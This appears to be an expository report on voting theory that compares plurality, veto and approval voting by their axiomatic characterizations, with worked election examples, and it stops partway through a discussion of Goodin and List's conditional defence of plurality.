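# Plurality, veto and approval voting: the axioms they share and the axioms that separate them

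## The three rules and what it means to classify them

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' opinions into a joint decision. Much of it concerns elections with several candidates for one post, where different counting methods can produce different winners from the same opinions. Plurality, veto and approval voting are three of the simplest methods. Each ballot either marks a candidate or does not, and adding up the marks gives the result.

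Under the plurality rule each voter names one favourite, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Endriss and Fioravanti (2024), in *Voting with Partial Orders*, call it the most widely used rule in practice. The winner need not have a majority. Zwicker (2016), in *Introduction to the theory of voting*, gives the example of the 1980 United States Senate race in New York, which the conservative Alfonse D'Amato won with 44.88% of the vote, against 43.54% and 11.05% for two liberal candidates.

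Under the veto rule, which many papers call anti-plurality, each voter names the candidate she least wants, and the candidate with the fewest such votes wins. Despite the rule's name, one voter's veto usually doesn't exclude a candidate by itself. In approval voting, a voter may approve as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

Plurality and veto need only one name from each voter, but theorists usually let the voter hand in a full ranking and read the name off it, from the top for plurality and from the bottom for veto. That makes it possible to run both rules on the same ballots. Here is an election with nine voters and three candidates, with a set of approvals added for each group:

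| Voters | Ranking, best to worst | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A |
| 3 | C, B, A | C |
| 2 | B, C, A | B and C |

The tallies come out as follows:

| Candidate | First places | Last places | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Plurality elects A, veto elects B, and approval voting elects C. Approval voting needs more information than the rankings, because a ranking does not determine how many candidates a voter approves. If the four voters in the first group had approved B as well as A, B would win with 6 approvals, even though their rankings would be the same.

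### Ties, symmetry and electorates of any size

From here on, a voting rule is a function that takes the ballots of any finite electorate and returns a nonempty set of winners. The set usually contains one candidate, but the definition must allow for more because two very modest requirements make some ties unavoidable.

Plurality, veto and approval voting all satisfy anonymity and neutrality. Anonymity means that renaming the voters does not change the result, so it doesn't matter who cast which ballot. Neutrality means that renaming the candidates renames the winners in the same way, so no candidate has a built-in advantage.

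Suppose that three voters rank A, B, C, three rank B, C, A, and three rank C, A, B. Renaming A as B, B as C, and C as A turns the first group's ballots into the second group's, the second's into the third's, and the third's into the first's, so the renamed election contains the same ballots cast by different voters. Anonymity implies that the winners are the same as before, and neutrality implies that they are the old winners renamed. The only nonempty set of candidates that this renaming leaves unchanged is {A, B, C}, so every anonymous and neutral rule declares a three-way tie.

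Zwicker states the general result, due to Hervé Moulin. A candidate is Pareto dominated if every voter ranks the same other candidate higher. If the number of voters is divisible by at least one whole number from 2 up to the number of candidates, then no anonymous and neutral rule that always rejects Pareto dominated candidates can always return a single winner. The condition on dominated candidates is needed because, with two voters who rank A, B, C and B, A, C, a rule could otherwise be anonymous and neutral and still avoid a tie by electing C, whom both voters rank last.

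Real elections break ties by giving up one of the symmetries. Under the French electoral code the older candidate wins a tie, which violates neutrality, and giving a chairman the casting vote violates anonymity. Theorists mostly keep the symmetries and let a rule select a set of winners.

The rules are defined for any finite electorate because some axioms compare elections with different numbers of voters. The most important of these is reinforcement, which concerns what happens when two electorates merge. Such an axiom cannot be stated for a rule that works only for a fixed list of nine people. Endriss and Fioravanti therefore assume an infinite supply of potential voters, any finite group of whom may take part in an election.

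Anonymity is then stronger than it looks. Merlin (2003) points out in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* that it now applies across different populations of the same size, so the result depends only on how many voters hold each ranking. With three candidates there are six possible rankings. If we list them alphabetically, from A, B, C to C, B, A, the nine-voter election reduces to the counts (4, 0, 0, 2, 0, 3).

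### When two score vectors define the same rule

Plurality and veto are both positional scoring rules. Such a rule assigns a number of points to each place on a ballot, adds up each candidate's points, and elects whoever has the highest total. The list of points is called the score vector. With three candidates, plurality has the vector (1, 0, 0) and veto has (1, 1, 0), so under veto a candidate gets a point from every ballot that does not rank her last.

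Endriss and Fioravanti score veto differently, giving 0 points for every place except the last, which gets −1. In the nine-voter election, (1, 1, 0) gives A, B and C totals of 4, 9 and 5, while (0, 0, −1) gives −5, 0 and −4. Each total is nine lower, one point per voter, so the order is the same. In general, adding a constant to every entry of a vector changes all the totals by the same amount, and multiplying every entry by a positive number scales the gaps between totals without reversing any. Two vectors define the same rule exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

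In this sense, plurality and veto are different rules when there are three or more candidates. Adding the same number to every entry of plurality's vector (1, 0, 0), or multiplying every entry by the same number, leaves second and third place with equal scores, but veto gives them different scores. With only two candidates, both rules have the vector (1, 0) and are the same, because naming the better candidate amounts to naming the worse.

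Rescaling also shows that plurality and veto are the two ends of a range of rules. If points never rise down the ballot and first place is worth more than last, one can rescale any three-candidate vector to (1, *t*, 0), with *t* from 0 to 1. Plurality is *t* = 0, veto is *t* = 1, and the Borda rule, which gives 2, 1 and 0 points, is *t* = 1/2. In the nine-voter election, A scores 4, B scores 2 + 7*t*, and C scores 3 + 2*t*. A wins when *t* is below 2/7, A and B tie at 2/7, and B wins above it. C overtakes A only when *t* passes 1/2, where B already leads both, so no vector of this kind elects C, the approval winner. Approval voting falls outside this range because its result depends on which candidates each voter approves, and the rankings don't include that information.

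The multiple has to be positive. Multiplying the veto vector (0, 0, −1) by −1 gives (0, 0, 1), which elects the candidate with the most last places. In the nine-voter election that is A, the only candidate whom a majority ranked last. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (Goto, 2026) calls this perverse rule "inverse Plurality", a name easily taken to mean veto.

Other authors use the same name for veto. Baharad and Nitzan (2005) characterize veto in *The inverse plurality rule*, and *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions* (2016) defines the inverse plurality rule as choosing the options that the fewest criteria rank last. In its worked example, options *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are ranked last 3, 1, 0 and 4 times, so the rule chooses *c*. Under Goto's definition, it would choose *d*. Readers should check which definition a theorem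 about "inverse plurality" uses before applying the theorem.

### What a characterization proves

The other way to classify rules is by how they behave. In social choice theory, an axiom is a precisely stated property that someone has argued a voting rule ought to have. People can and do dispute these axioms, unlike a logician's axioms, which are obviously true. *What's in an axiom?* (Endriss and Schmidtlein, 2025) suggests treating an axiom as the set of all rules that satisfy it. A list of axioms then picks out the rules that belong to all of those sets. If there are no such rules, the result is an impossibility theorem. If there is exactly one rule, or exactly one recognisable family of rules, the result is a characterization.

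With three voters and two candidates, X and Y, we can count by hand how many rules each axiom leaves. The voters can fill in their ballots in 8 ways, and for each of these a rule can elect X, elect Y or declare a tie, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. Neutrality requires that swapping X and Y on every ballot also swaps them in the result. The 8 sets of ballots therefore form 4 pairs in which one result fixes the other, leaving 3⁴ = 81 rules. (Endriss and Schmidtlein work out the general formula. They report that neutrality excludes 0.9375 of all rules in this case, but their formula gives about 0.988.) Anonymity requires the result to depend only on the number of votes for X. Under both axioms, only the results for three votes and two votes for X remain open, so 3² = 9 rules are left.

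The third axiom, positive responsiveness, requires that if a candidate is among the winners and one voter switches to her, she becomes the sole winner. If X had two of the three votes but did not win outright, Y would be winning or tied with one vote. By neutrality, X would also be winning or tied with one vote. A switch from one vote to two would then have to make X the sole winner, which is a contradiction. So X wins with two votes and, by the same axiom, with three. Of the 6,561 rules, only majority rule is left. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for any number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies these three axioms.

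The list of axioms and the rule are mathematically interchangeable, but one can attach reasons to the axioms that are hard to see in the rule. The instruction "count the first places", for example, does not show which principles a community accepts or gives up by adopting it. Endriss and Schmidtlein take this argument from Philippe Mongin, a critic of how economists use axioms, and it answers the possible objection that axioms are a roundabout way to describe counting votes.

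A characterization does not show that its rule is best. Anyone who rejects one of the axioms can ignore the conclusion, and a single rule can have many characterizations that appeal to different principles. Brandl and Peters, in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*, give eight for approval voting alone. The force of each depends on how contestable its axioms are. Zwicker places anonymity and neutrality among the minimal demands, which many rules meet and which can be imposed with little loss. Most of the argument is about axioms of middling strength, such as reinforcement. Some interesting rules satisfy them, but requiring any one of them means giving up other attractive rules.

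Merlin describes a pattern that proofs for particular scoring rules tend to follow. A general theorem first excludes every rule that is not a scoring rule. The author then adds one or two axioms, checks that the rule in question satisfies them, and constructs an election in which every other scoring rule violates at least one of these axioms.

A careful author also shows that each axiom is needed by giving a rule that violates it but satisfies all the others. If no such rule exists, the axiom follows from the others and the theorem holds without it. For May's theorem, a dictatorship violates only anonymity, a rule that always elects X violates only neutrality, and a rule that always declares a tie violates only positive responsiveness.

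A counterexample showing that an axiom is needed doesn't have to be a voting rule anyone would recommend. Goto characterizes plurality by anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and a condition on adding near-copies of candidates. To show that reinforcement is needed, Goto uses a rule that agrees with plurality when the number of voters is odd and elects every candidate with at least one first place when it is even. Suppose A, B and C have 2, 1 and 0 first places in one group of three voters, and 2, 0 and 1 in another. Each group elects A alone, but the merged group of six elects all three candidates, violating reinforcement.

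A theorem can include an unnecessary axiom for years if nobody checks whether it is needed. J. T. Richelson's 1978 characterization of plurality included continuity, roughly the requirement that a small group cannot overrule a large enough majority. Merlin reports that Stephen Ching proved the theorem without it, in a paper published in 1996.

Rules are easiest to compare when they take the same ballots. Veto and plurality can both take rankings, but approval voting takes sets of candidates. A requirement such as "never elect a Pareto dominated candidate" refers to rankings, so it has no direct meaning for approval ballots. For this reason theorists do not generally count approval voting as a social choice function, the usual term for a rule that turns rankings into winners, although Zwicker notes that it becomes one if voters may rank candidates as equal. Ceron and Gonzalez argue in *Approval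 voting without ballot restrictions* that fixing the ballot at the outset makes approval voting hard to compare formally with a rule like Borda and rules out asking whether the choice of ballot itself matters. Reinforcement avoids this problem because it refers only to electorates and their winners, so it makes sense for any kind of ballot.

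## Reinforcement and the family of scoring rules

Let F(R) be the set of winners that a voting rule F selects when an electorate casts ballots R, and let R + R′ be the combined ballots of two electorates with no voter in common. The rule satisfies reinforcement if F(R + R′) = F(R) ∩ F(R′) whenever F(R) and F(R′) share at least one candidate. If they share none, the axiom does not restrict F(R + R′).

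The equation imposes two requirements, which Myerson (1995) motivates separately in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*. A candidate who wins in both districts should win in their union, and a candidate who lost to her in either district should not tie with her in the union. So if A and B tie in one district and A alone wins the other, A alone must win the merged election. Merlin records that H. Peyton Young called this axiom consistency, John H. Smith called it separability, and Fine and Fine called it elimination.

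Any rule that adds up points satisfies reinforcement. Suppose A is among the winners in both districts. Her total in each district is at least as high as any rival's, so her combined total is too. A rival who lost in one district has a lower total than A there and no higher total in the other, so that rival loses the merged election. A rival who won in both has the same total as A in each, so the two still tie. The argument doesn't depend on where the points come from, so it covers plurality, veto, Borda and approval voting.

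### Rules that violate reinforcement

Instant runoff also counts first places, but in rounds. After each count, it eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and deletes her from every ballot, until one candidate is left. Two districts could have 13 voters each. In the first, four voters rank A, B, C, three rank B, A, C, and six put C first. In the second, four rank A, B, C, three rank C, A, B, and six put B first.

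| Electorate | First places for A, B, C | Eliminated first | Final count | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 4, 3, 6 | B | A 7, C 6 | A |
| District 2 | 4, 6, 3 | C | A 7, B 6 | A |
| Merged | 8, 9, 9 | A | B 17, C 9 | B |

A wins both districts but comes last when they are merged. In each district, a different opponent has the fewest first choices and is eliminated first. The eliminated opponent's three supporters then transfer their votes to A, which puts her ahead of the remaining opponent. In the merged electorate, A has the fewest first choices, so she is eliminated before she can receive any transfers.

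Myerson gives a reason to care about reinforcement even when an election isn't divided into districts. Suppose a bloc of voters is considering changing its votes. If the change can replace A with B as the winner given some set of other ballots, it should never replace B with A given another set. Otherwise a bloc that prefers B and doesn't know how the others will vote can't tell whether the change would help B or A. Myerson calls this condition nonreversal, states that reinforcement implies it, and proves the converse for any rule that declares a tie among all candidates when nobody votes.

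The 13 voters of District 1 illustrate the problem. When they join the voters of District 2, the winner changes from A to B. When they instead join six voters, one for each possible ranking, a tie among all the candidates becomes a win for A alone. No scoring rule could produce this reversal from the same ballots, because these 13 voters would change the gap between A's and B's scores by the same amount in both cases.

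Reinforcement also excludes a large and respected group of rules. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in head-to-head majority comparisons, and a Condorcet extension is a rule that elects her whenever she exists. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, note that critics have held the "reinforcement paradox" against these rules. Eleven voters are enough to produce it:

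- Six voters hold the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, two voters each. As with the nine-voter cycle earlier, anonymity and neutrality force a three-way tie.
- Five voters form a second electorate, in which three rank A, C, B and two rank C, B, A. A beats both rivals by 3 to 2, so a Condorcet extension elects A.

Reinforcement then requires A to be the sole winner of the merged election. But among the eleven voters, C beats A by 6 to 5 and B by 7 to 4, so a Condorcet extension must elect C. Therefore, with three candidates, no anonymous and neutral Condorcet extension can satisfy this form of reinforcement.

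### The Smith–Young theorem

Suppose that ballots are rankings and a voting rule selects a set of winners. The positional scoring rules, which add up the points candidates receive for their positions on the ballots, are then the only rules that combine reinforcement with anonymity, neutrality and a further axiom called continuity, and all of them do so. Young proved this in 1975. Smith (1973), in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, had proved a corresponding result for procedures that rank all the candidates.

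Continuity means that for any two electorates R and R′ there is a number N such that F(*n*R + R′) is contained in F(R) for every *n* above N, where *n*R is *n* copies of R. In the nine-voter election from the previous section, A has 4 first places, C has 3 and B has 2. Add ten voters who put C first. With *n* copies of the original nine, A has 4*n* first places and C has 3*n* + 10, so under plurality A wins alone once *n* passes 10. Myerson calls the axiom "overwhelming majority", which describes its purpose better. The smaller electorate can still break ties among the larger one's winners.

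The theorem does not require scores to fall from the top of the ballot to the bottom, as Endriss (2021) points out in *Voting Rules and Characterisation Results*. The family therefore includes the rule that elects the candidate with the most last places, and the trivial rule that gives every place the same score and always declares a tie. Smith's version adds a monotonicity condition that puts the scores in their natural order.

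### How the proof finds the scores

Merlin sets out Young's proof for rules that return a ranking of the candidates, with ties allowed. For these rules, reinforcement applies to each pair of candidates. If A ranks above B in one electorate and above or tied with B in another, A ranks above B when the two electorates are merged. If A and B are tied in both, they remain tied. Three candidates are enough to show how the argument works.

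By anonymity, an electorate is a list of six counts, one for each ranking, and merging electorates means adding their lists. The rule can be extended to lists with negative or fractional entries. An electorate with one voter for each ranking is symmetric, so all candidates tie in it, and by reinforcement, merging it with another electorate doesn't change the other's result. A list with negative entries therefore gets the result of the list produced by adding enough symmetric electorates to make every entry nonnegative. Copying an electorate *k* times doesn't change its result either, so a list with fractional entries gets the result of the whole-number list produced by multiplying by a common denominator. The rule then gives a result at every point with rational coordinates in a six-dimensional space.

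Most of those dimensions turn out not to matter. To compare A with B, let *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ be A's number of first, second and third places minus B's. These three numbers sum to zero, because each candidate occupies one place on every ballot. The proof shows that the comparison depends on nothing else. If two electorates have the same three differences, then subtracting one list from the other leaves a list for which all three are zero. Every such list is a combination of these four sets of ballots:

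- A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B
- A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C
- C, A, B and C, B, A
- A, C, B and B, C, A

In each set, some renaming of the candidates that turns A into B leaves the ballots unchanged. In the first two sets, the renaming cycles all three candidates, and in the last two it only swaps A and B. By neutrality, A and B tie in each set, and by reinforcement they tie in every combination of the sets. Adding such a combination to an electorate can't change how A compares with B.

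So the six-dimensional space shrinks to a plane, whose points are the triples (*d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃) that sum to zero. Suppose A ranks above B at two points of this plane. A weighted average of the two points is, apart from scale, a merger of copies of the two electorates, so A ranks above B there too. The region where A is ahead is therefore convex, in the sense that it contains every rational point between any two of its points. The region where B is ahead is convex for the same reason. It is also the reflection of the first region through the origin, because swapping the names A and B reverses the sign of all three differences.

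Unless the rule always declares a tie, no patch of ties with positive area can separate the two regions. If there were such a patch, a small enough move from a point inside it towards a point where A is ahead would end at another tie. But the new point is a mixture of a tie and a lead for A, so by reinforcement A must be ahead there, which is a contradiction.

A straight line separates any two convex regions that do not overlap, and here the line runs through the origin. Its equation is *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + *s*₃*d*₃ = 0. The left-hand side is A's total score minus B's when first, second and third places earn *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ points, so the coefficients are the scores. For plurality the line is *d*₁ = 0, for veto it is *d*₃ = 0, and for Borda it is *d*₁ = *d*₃. By neutrality, the same scores work for every other pair of candidates.

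The geometry also shows why instant runoff fails reinforcement. Both districts correspond to points in the region where A wins. Because they are equally large, the merged electorate corresponds to the point halfway between them. That point lies in the region where B wins, so A's region isn't convex.

The proof is harder for a rule that returns only winners, because the result doesn't show how A compares with B when C wins. Myerson separates the electorates that elect A alone from those that elect B alone. No mixture of the first kind can equal a mixture of the second, because the merged electorate would have to elect both A alone and B alone. The separation gives each type of ballot a weight for each pair of candidates. Myerson then uses the duality theorem of linear programming to show that all these weights are differences between the scores of individual candidates.

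### Without continuity

The separating line determines the result on either side of it, but not on the line itself. Continuity forces a tie there, because one can approach a point on the line from A's side and from B's side, and only a tie is compatible with both. Without continuity, the rule can use a second score vector to separate the points on the line, where the first vector produces a tie. This step can be repeated, and Merlin shows that with *m* candidates the resulting list has at most *m* − 1 vectors. The theorem without continuity therefore gives the composite scoring rules, which include the ordinary scoring rules as a special case.

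Plurality with ties broken in favour of the candidate with the fewest last places satisfies reinforcement, because both counts add up across electorates and the second matters only when the first is level. But it fails continuity. If one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks B, C, A, then A and B have one first place each, and B wins because A has one last place and B has none. B also wins in a million copies of this electorate, but if one more voter puts A first, A wins by 1,000,001 first places to 1,000,000. Continuity fails because no number of copies can outweigh that one ballot.

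This is less serious than it looks, because the two million voters were evenly divided on first places and B was ahead only on the tie-break. Any community that settles ties by a second count has accepted the same behaviour. With at most *n* voters, the rule also gives exactly the same results as an ordinary scoring rule with scores 1, 0 and −1/(*n* + 1), because all the last places together can never outweigh one first place. The two differ only if one set of scores must work for every size of electorate. Smith's introduction describes the generalized rules as point systems that allow infinitesimal points. In these terms, a last place lowers a candidate's score by an amount smaller than any positive real number.

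Continuity is the easiest of the theorem's four axioms to drop, because without it the family gains only rules that break ties in more elaborate ways.

### Ballots that are not rankings

Smith and Young both assumed that each voter submits a ranking, which excludes approval voting. Myerson gives an example of two voters who both rank A, B, C but should vote differently under approval voting. The first values the three candidates at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the second at 1, 0.9 and 0. Suppose that every pair of candidates is equally likely to be in a race close enough for one vote to affect. Approving B as well as A helps in a race between B and C and hurts in a race between A and B. The first voter could gain 0.1 and lose 0.9, so she should approve only A. The second could gain 0.9 and lose 0.1, so she should approve both A and B.

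Myerson therefore starts from an arbitrary finite set of permitted ballots. An election result is a list of how many voters cast each type of ballot, so every rule is automatically anonymous. Because a ballot need not contain any candidates' names, neutrality now requires that for every renaming of the candidates, some relabelling of the ballots leaves the rule unchanged. With this version of neutrality, reinforcement and continuity again imply that the rule is a scoring rule, in which each type of ballot gives each candidate a fixed number of points and the highest total wins.

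In approval voting, a ballot is a set of candidates and gives one point to each candidate in the set. One theorem therefore covers approval voting, plurality and veto as members of the same family. But the family is now larger. Endriss mentions a rule that uses the same ballots as approval voting but splits one point evenly among the candidates a voter approves. Both rules satisfy all of Myerson's axioms, yet they can elect different candidates. If three voters approve only A and four approve B and C, approval voting gives A 3 points and the others 4 each, so B and C tie for first. The splitting rule gives A 3 points and the others 2 each, so A wins.

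Besides securing fair treatment, neutrality is needed in this theorem to guarantee that the rule is a scoring rule. Myerson constructs a rule with four candidates and three types of ballot (red, yellow and blue) in which each colour contributes a fixed amount to one candidate's balance against another. A candidate wins if her balance against every rival is at least zero. When the three colours are equally common, the first candidate beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Scores could not produce this cycle, because if the first candidate's total is higher than the second's and the second's is higher than the third's, the first's must also be higher than the third's. The rule still selects a winner, because the fourth candidate beats all three. It satisfies reinforcement and continuity, but it is neither neutral nor a scoring rule.

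*Variable-population voting rules* (Pivato 2013) shows that this example is typical. Reinforcement by itself holds exactly for balance rules, which make pairwise comparisons of this kind. Among rules that also satisfy a form of neutrality, it holds exactly for scoring rules. The result assumes no structure on the ballots and doesn't need continuity, but it requires a broader definition of a score. Scores come from a linearly ordered abelian group, whose elements can be added, subtracted and compared, and may include infinitesimals. For example, a score can be a pair consisting of a candidate's number of first places and minus her number of last places, compared by the first entry and then by the second. Plurality with its tie-break is therefore a scoring rule.

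### Elimination rules that output rankings

Smith discussed runoff systems in 1973 and found that they satisfy only weak versions of reinforcement and monotonicity, but had no theorem to characterize these systems. Recent progress has come from using them to rank all the candidates instead of choosing a winner. Several rankings may tie. Reinforcement then means that if two electorates share some winning rankings, exactly those rankings win when the electorates merge.

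This requirement differs from reinforcement for winners, and some rules satisfy one but not the other. The Kemeny rule selects the rankings that can be reached from the voters' ballots with the fewest total swaps of neighbouring candidates. Because it is a Condorcet extension, it violates reinforcement for winners, but it satisfies reinforcement for rankings. *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977) showed that Kemeny's is the only rule that combines reinforcement for rankings with Condorcet's principle, neutrality and the Pareto property.

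Lederer, in *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation*, studies four rules that build a ranking step by step, deleting each candidate from the ballots once she has a place:

- Instant Runoff puts the candidate with the fewest first places in the lowest free position.
- Sequential Plurality puts the candidate with the most first places in the highest free position.
- Veto Runoff, also known as the Coombs rule, puts the candidate with the most last places in the lowest free position.
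- Sequential Veto puts the candidate with the fewest last places in the highest free position.

The four rules can produce very different rankings from the same votes. In Lederer's example, five voters rank A > C > B, four rank B > C > A, and three rank C > B > A. Sequential Plurality returns A > C > B, Instant Runoff returns B > A > C, and both veto-based rules return C > B > A.

All four violate reinforcement for rankings, though only when ties occur. Two small electorates show this for Instant Runoff. The first has one voter, who ranks A, B, C. B and C have no first places, so either can be eliminated first, and the rule returns both A, B, C and A, C, B. In the second, three voters rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A, and two rank C, A, B. B and C again tie for the fewest first places. If C is eliminated, A beats B by 5 to 2, which gives A, B, C. If B is eliminated, C beats A by 4 to 3, which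 gives C, A, B. The two electorates share only the ranking A, B, C, so reinforcement requires the merged election to return that ranking alone. But B and C still tie for the fewest first places among the eight voters, and if B is eliminated, A and C tie 4 to 4, so Instant Runoff also returns A, C, B and C, A, B.

The four rules do satisfy a weaker axiom, which Lederer calls quasi-reinforcement. It requires that if every winning ranking of R also wins in R′, then the merged electorate has exactly the winning rankings of R. It doesn't apply to the example, where neither set of winning rankings contains the other. The proof follows the steps that build the ranking. If a ranking wins in both electorates, the choice at every step is a best possible one in both, and so also in their union. If a ranking does not win in R, it differs at some step from one that does, and its choice there is strictly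 worse in R and no better in R′.

Quasi-reinforcement and reinforcement require the same thing whenever either electorate has a unique winning ranking. Lederer calls the difference between them seemingly negligible in practice, but it has caused confusion. In *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022) study the general class that contains the four rules. Lederer reports that their conference paper wrongly said that these rules satisfy reinforcement, and that the later journal version says, without explanation, that they fail it.

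Instant runoff still fails reinforcement as a method for choosing one winner. The two districts at the start of this discussion give the rankings A, C, B and A, B, C, each without a tie. They agree on the winner but not on the ranking, so even full reinforcement for rankings would permit the merged ranking B, C, A. A version of the axiom is easier to satisfy when it requires the districts to agree on more before it applies.

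Lederer characterizes each of the four rules by adding axioms to anonymity, neutrality, continuity and quasi-reinforcement. One added axiom, independence at the top (or bottom), requires that when the top (or bottom) candidate of a winning ranking is deleted from all the ballots, the rest of that ranking still wins. The Kemeny rule satisfies both versions.

| Rule | Form of reinforcement | Independence | Additional axioms |
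|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Full | Top and bottom | Faithfulness |
| Instant Runoff | Quasi | Bottom | Minority protection |
| Sequential Plurality | Quasi | Top | Faithfulness, prefix-stability |
| Veto Runoff | Quasi | Bottom | Faithfulness, suffix-stability |
| Sequential Veto | Quasi | Top | Minority rejection |

Faithfulness here means that when there is only one voter, that voter's ranking is the only outcome. Minority protection requires that with *m* candidates, anyone whom more than 1/*m* of the voters put first must not finish last. Instant Runoff satisfies it because the candidate who finishes last has the fewest first places, which can't be more than the average. Minority rejection requires that a candidate whom more than 1/*m* of the voters put last must not finish first. Prefix-stability protects the upper part of the outcome from changes that voters make below all the candidates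 in that part, and suffix-stability does the same for the lower part.

The mirror images come from a correspondence that Boehmer and colleagues had proved. Sequential Veto gives the same outcome as reversing every ballot, applying Instant Runoff, and reversing the result. Sequential Plurality and Veto Runoff correspond in the same way. The correspondence between plurality and veto therefore still holds when they are used to eliminate candidates in rounds, even though the resulting rules are no longer scoring rules.

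### The choice that remains

Every scoring rule satisfies reinforcement, so the axiom cannot distinguish plurality, veto and Borda from one another. With three candidates, it holds for every scoring vector (1, *t*, 0) from plurality (*t* = 0) through Borda (*t* = 1/2) to veto (*t* = 1).

To pick out a single rule, theorists have to add axioms about something other than merging electorates. Endriss and Fioravanti list six characterizations of plurality or veto that all start from anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement, and then add other conditions, for example that only the top of each ballot, or only the bottom, may affect the result.

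## How the ballot determines the rule

With two candidates, a vote for one is a vote against the other, so plurality and veto coincide. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only two-candidate rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states the result as a characterization of plurality, but it is equally a characterization of veto. With three or more candidates, the rule that May's axioms lead to depends on what voters are allowed to write on their ballots.

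### The swap argument

*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) proves May's theorem for any number of voters, using the argument given for three voters in the first section of this report. If the candidate with fewer votes were among the winners, enough of her rival's supporters could switch to her to swap the two totals. Positive responsiveness would then make her the sole winner, but anonymity and neutrality would require her rival to win too.

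Goodin and List (2006), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, extend the argument to any number of candidates, provided each voter names one candidate or abstains. They show that plurality is the only rule that accepts every possible combination of these votes and satisfies May's three axioms. Positive responsiveness now means that if a candidate is among the winners and one or more voters switch their votes to her from another candidate, she becomes the sole winner.

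In the nine-voter election from the first section, A has 4 first places, B has 2 and C has 3. Suppose that voters vote for their first choices and that C is among the winners. Exchanging the names A and C gives A 3 votes, B 2 and C 4, and by neutrality A must then be among the winners. But moving one vote from A to C in the original election produces the same vote counts, so by positive responsiveness C must be the sole winner. This is a contradiction, so C cannot win the original election. The same argument excludes B, with two votes moved instead of one. If two candidates have equally many votes, exchanging their names changes nothing, so either both win or neither does.

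The argument compares two candidates at a time and leaves the other candidates' totals unchanged. It also keeps the number of voters fixed, so it doesn't need reinforcement. Where Young's theorem relies on reinforcement, this argument relies on positive responsiveness, which some theorists think is too strong. Krukowski (2023), in *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates*, cites Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly, who saw no clear reason to impose it.

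Krukowski replaces it with an axiom that Gerhard Woeginger had proposed for two candidates. Suppose we leave out each voter in turn, record the winner of each reduced election, and treat these winners as votes in a new election, with a tie counting as an abstention. The axiom requires the new election to have the same result as the original. For example, if the votes are A, A and B under plurality, leaving out either of the first two voters produces a tie, and leaving out the third makes A the winner. The new election therefore has one vote for A and two abstentions, so A wins both elections. A rule that declares a tie unless all votes cast are for the same candidate violates the axiom, because with these votes it gives a tie in the original election but elects A in the new one.

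This axiom, together with anonymity, neutrality and two mild conditions, again yields plurality. The first condition is that a candidate who receives all the votes cast wins. The second, which matters only with three candidates, is that nobody outside a two-way contest can win it. The theorem is less specific about ties than Goodin and List's, because the outcome of Krukowski's rules is either a single winner or a tie, with no indication of which candidates tied.

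### The same argument for veto

Goodin and List's argument also works when a name on a ballot counts against a candidate, though they do not discuss veto. Suppose each voter names one candidate to reject, or abstains. Positive responsiveness then means that a candidate who is among the winners becomes the sole winner if a voter moves a rejection from her to another candidate.

In the nine-voter election, A has 5 rejections (last places), B has none and C has 4. Suppose C were among the winners. If we exchanged the names B and C, B would have 4 rejections and C none, and by neutrality B would be among the winners. But we can also reach that election by moving four rejections from C to B, which would make C the sole winner. This is a contradiction, so C cannot win. In general, no candidate can win with more rejections than another candidate has, and candidates with equally many either all win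 or all lose, so the rule must be veto.

Voters in the two elections could hand in identical ballots, each with one name on it. The axioms lead to opposite ways of counting them because positive responsiveness depends on which change to a ballot helps a candidate, and the instructions to voters determine which change does.

### What approval ballots require beyond May's axioms

When voters may name as many candidates as they like, May's axioms no longer determine a single rule. Goodin and List point out that approval voting satisfies them, but so does the previous section's rule that splits each voter's single point among the candidates she approves.

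The reason is that their definition of positive responsiveness applies when a voter replaces one candidate on her ballot with another, which leaves the number of names unchanged. The axioms therefore don't settle how much a ballot with two names should count compared with a ballot with one. *Approval-Based Scoring Rules* (Endriss, 2025) states the general rule with a weight *w*ₖ for every ballot that approves *k* candidates, and any positive weights satisfy May's axioms. *Axiomatic analysis of approval-based scoring rules* (Bardal and Endriss, 2025) calls these size-approval rules. Approval voting gives every ballot size the same weight, and the splitting rule sets *w*ₖ = 1/*k*.

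Goodin and List exclude the other weights by strengthening anonymity. Ordinary anonymity requires that the result stay the same when officials shuffle the ballot papers. Their stronger version, optionwise anonymity, in effect has each voter fill in a separate paper for each candidate. Officials sort the papers into one box per candidate and shuffle each box, so nobody can tell which approvals came from the same voter.

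The splitting rule fails this test. In the previous section's example, where three voters approve only A and four approve B and C, it elects A. If instead three voters approve A and C, one approves B and C, and three approve only B, then A still has 3 approvals, and B and C still have 4 each. But the splitting rule now gives A 1.5 points, B 3.5 and C 2, so B wins.

With optionwise anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness, the swap argument works on the approval totals and yields approval voting. But optionwise anonymity is much more contestable than ordinary anonymity because it discards information about how many candidates each voter approved, and anyone who favours the splitting rule thinks this information should count. On ballots with a single name, the two versions of anonymity are equivalent, so the plurality theorem needs only ordinary anonymity.

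### The objection that the theorem takes the ballot as given

Goodin and List call their defence of plurality conditional because they do not defend the single-name ballot. They quote an example from Peter Fishburn in which 34 voters rank A over B over C, 33 rank B over C over A, and 33 rank C over B over A.

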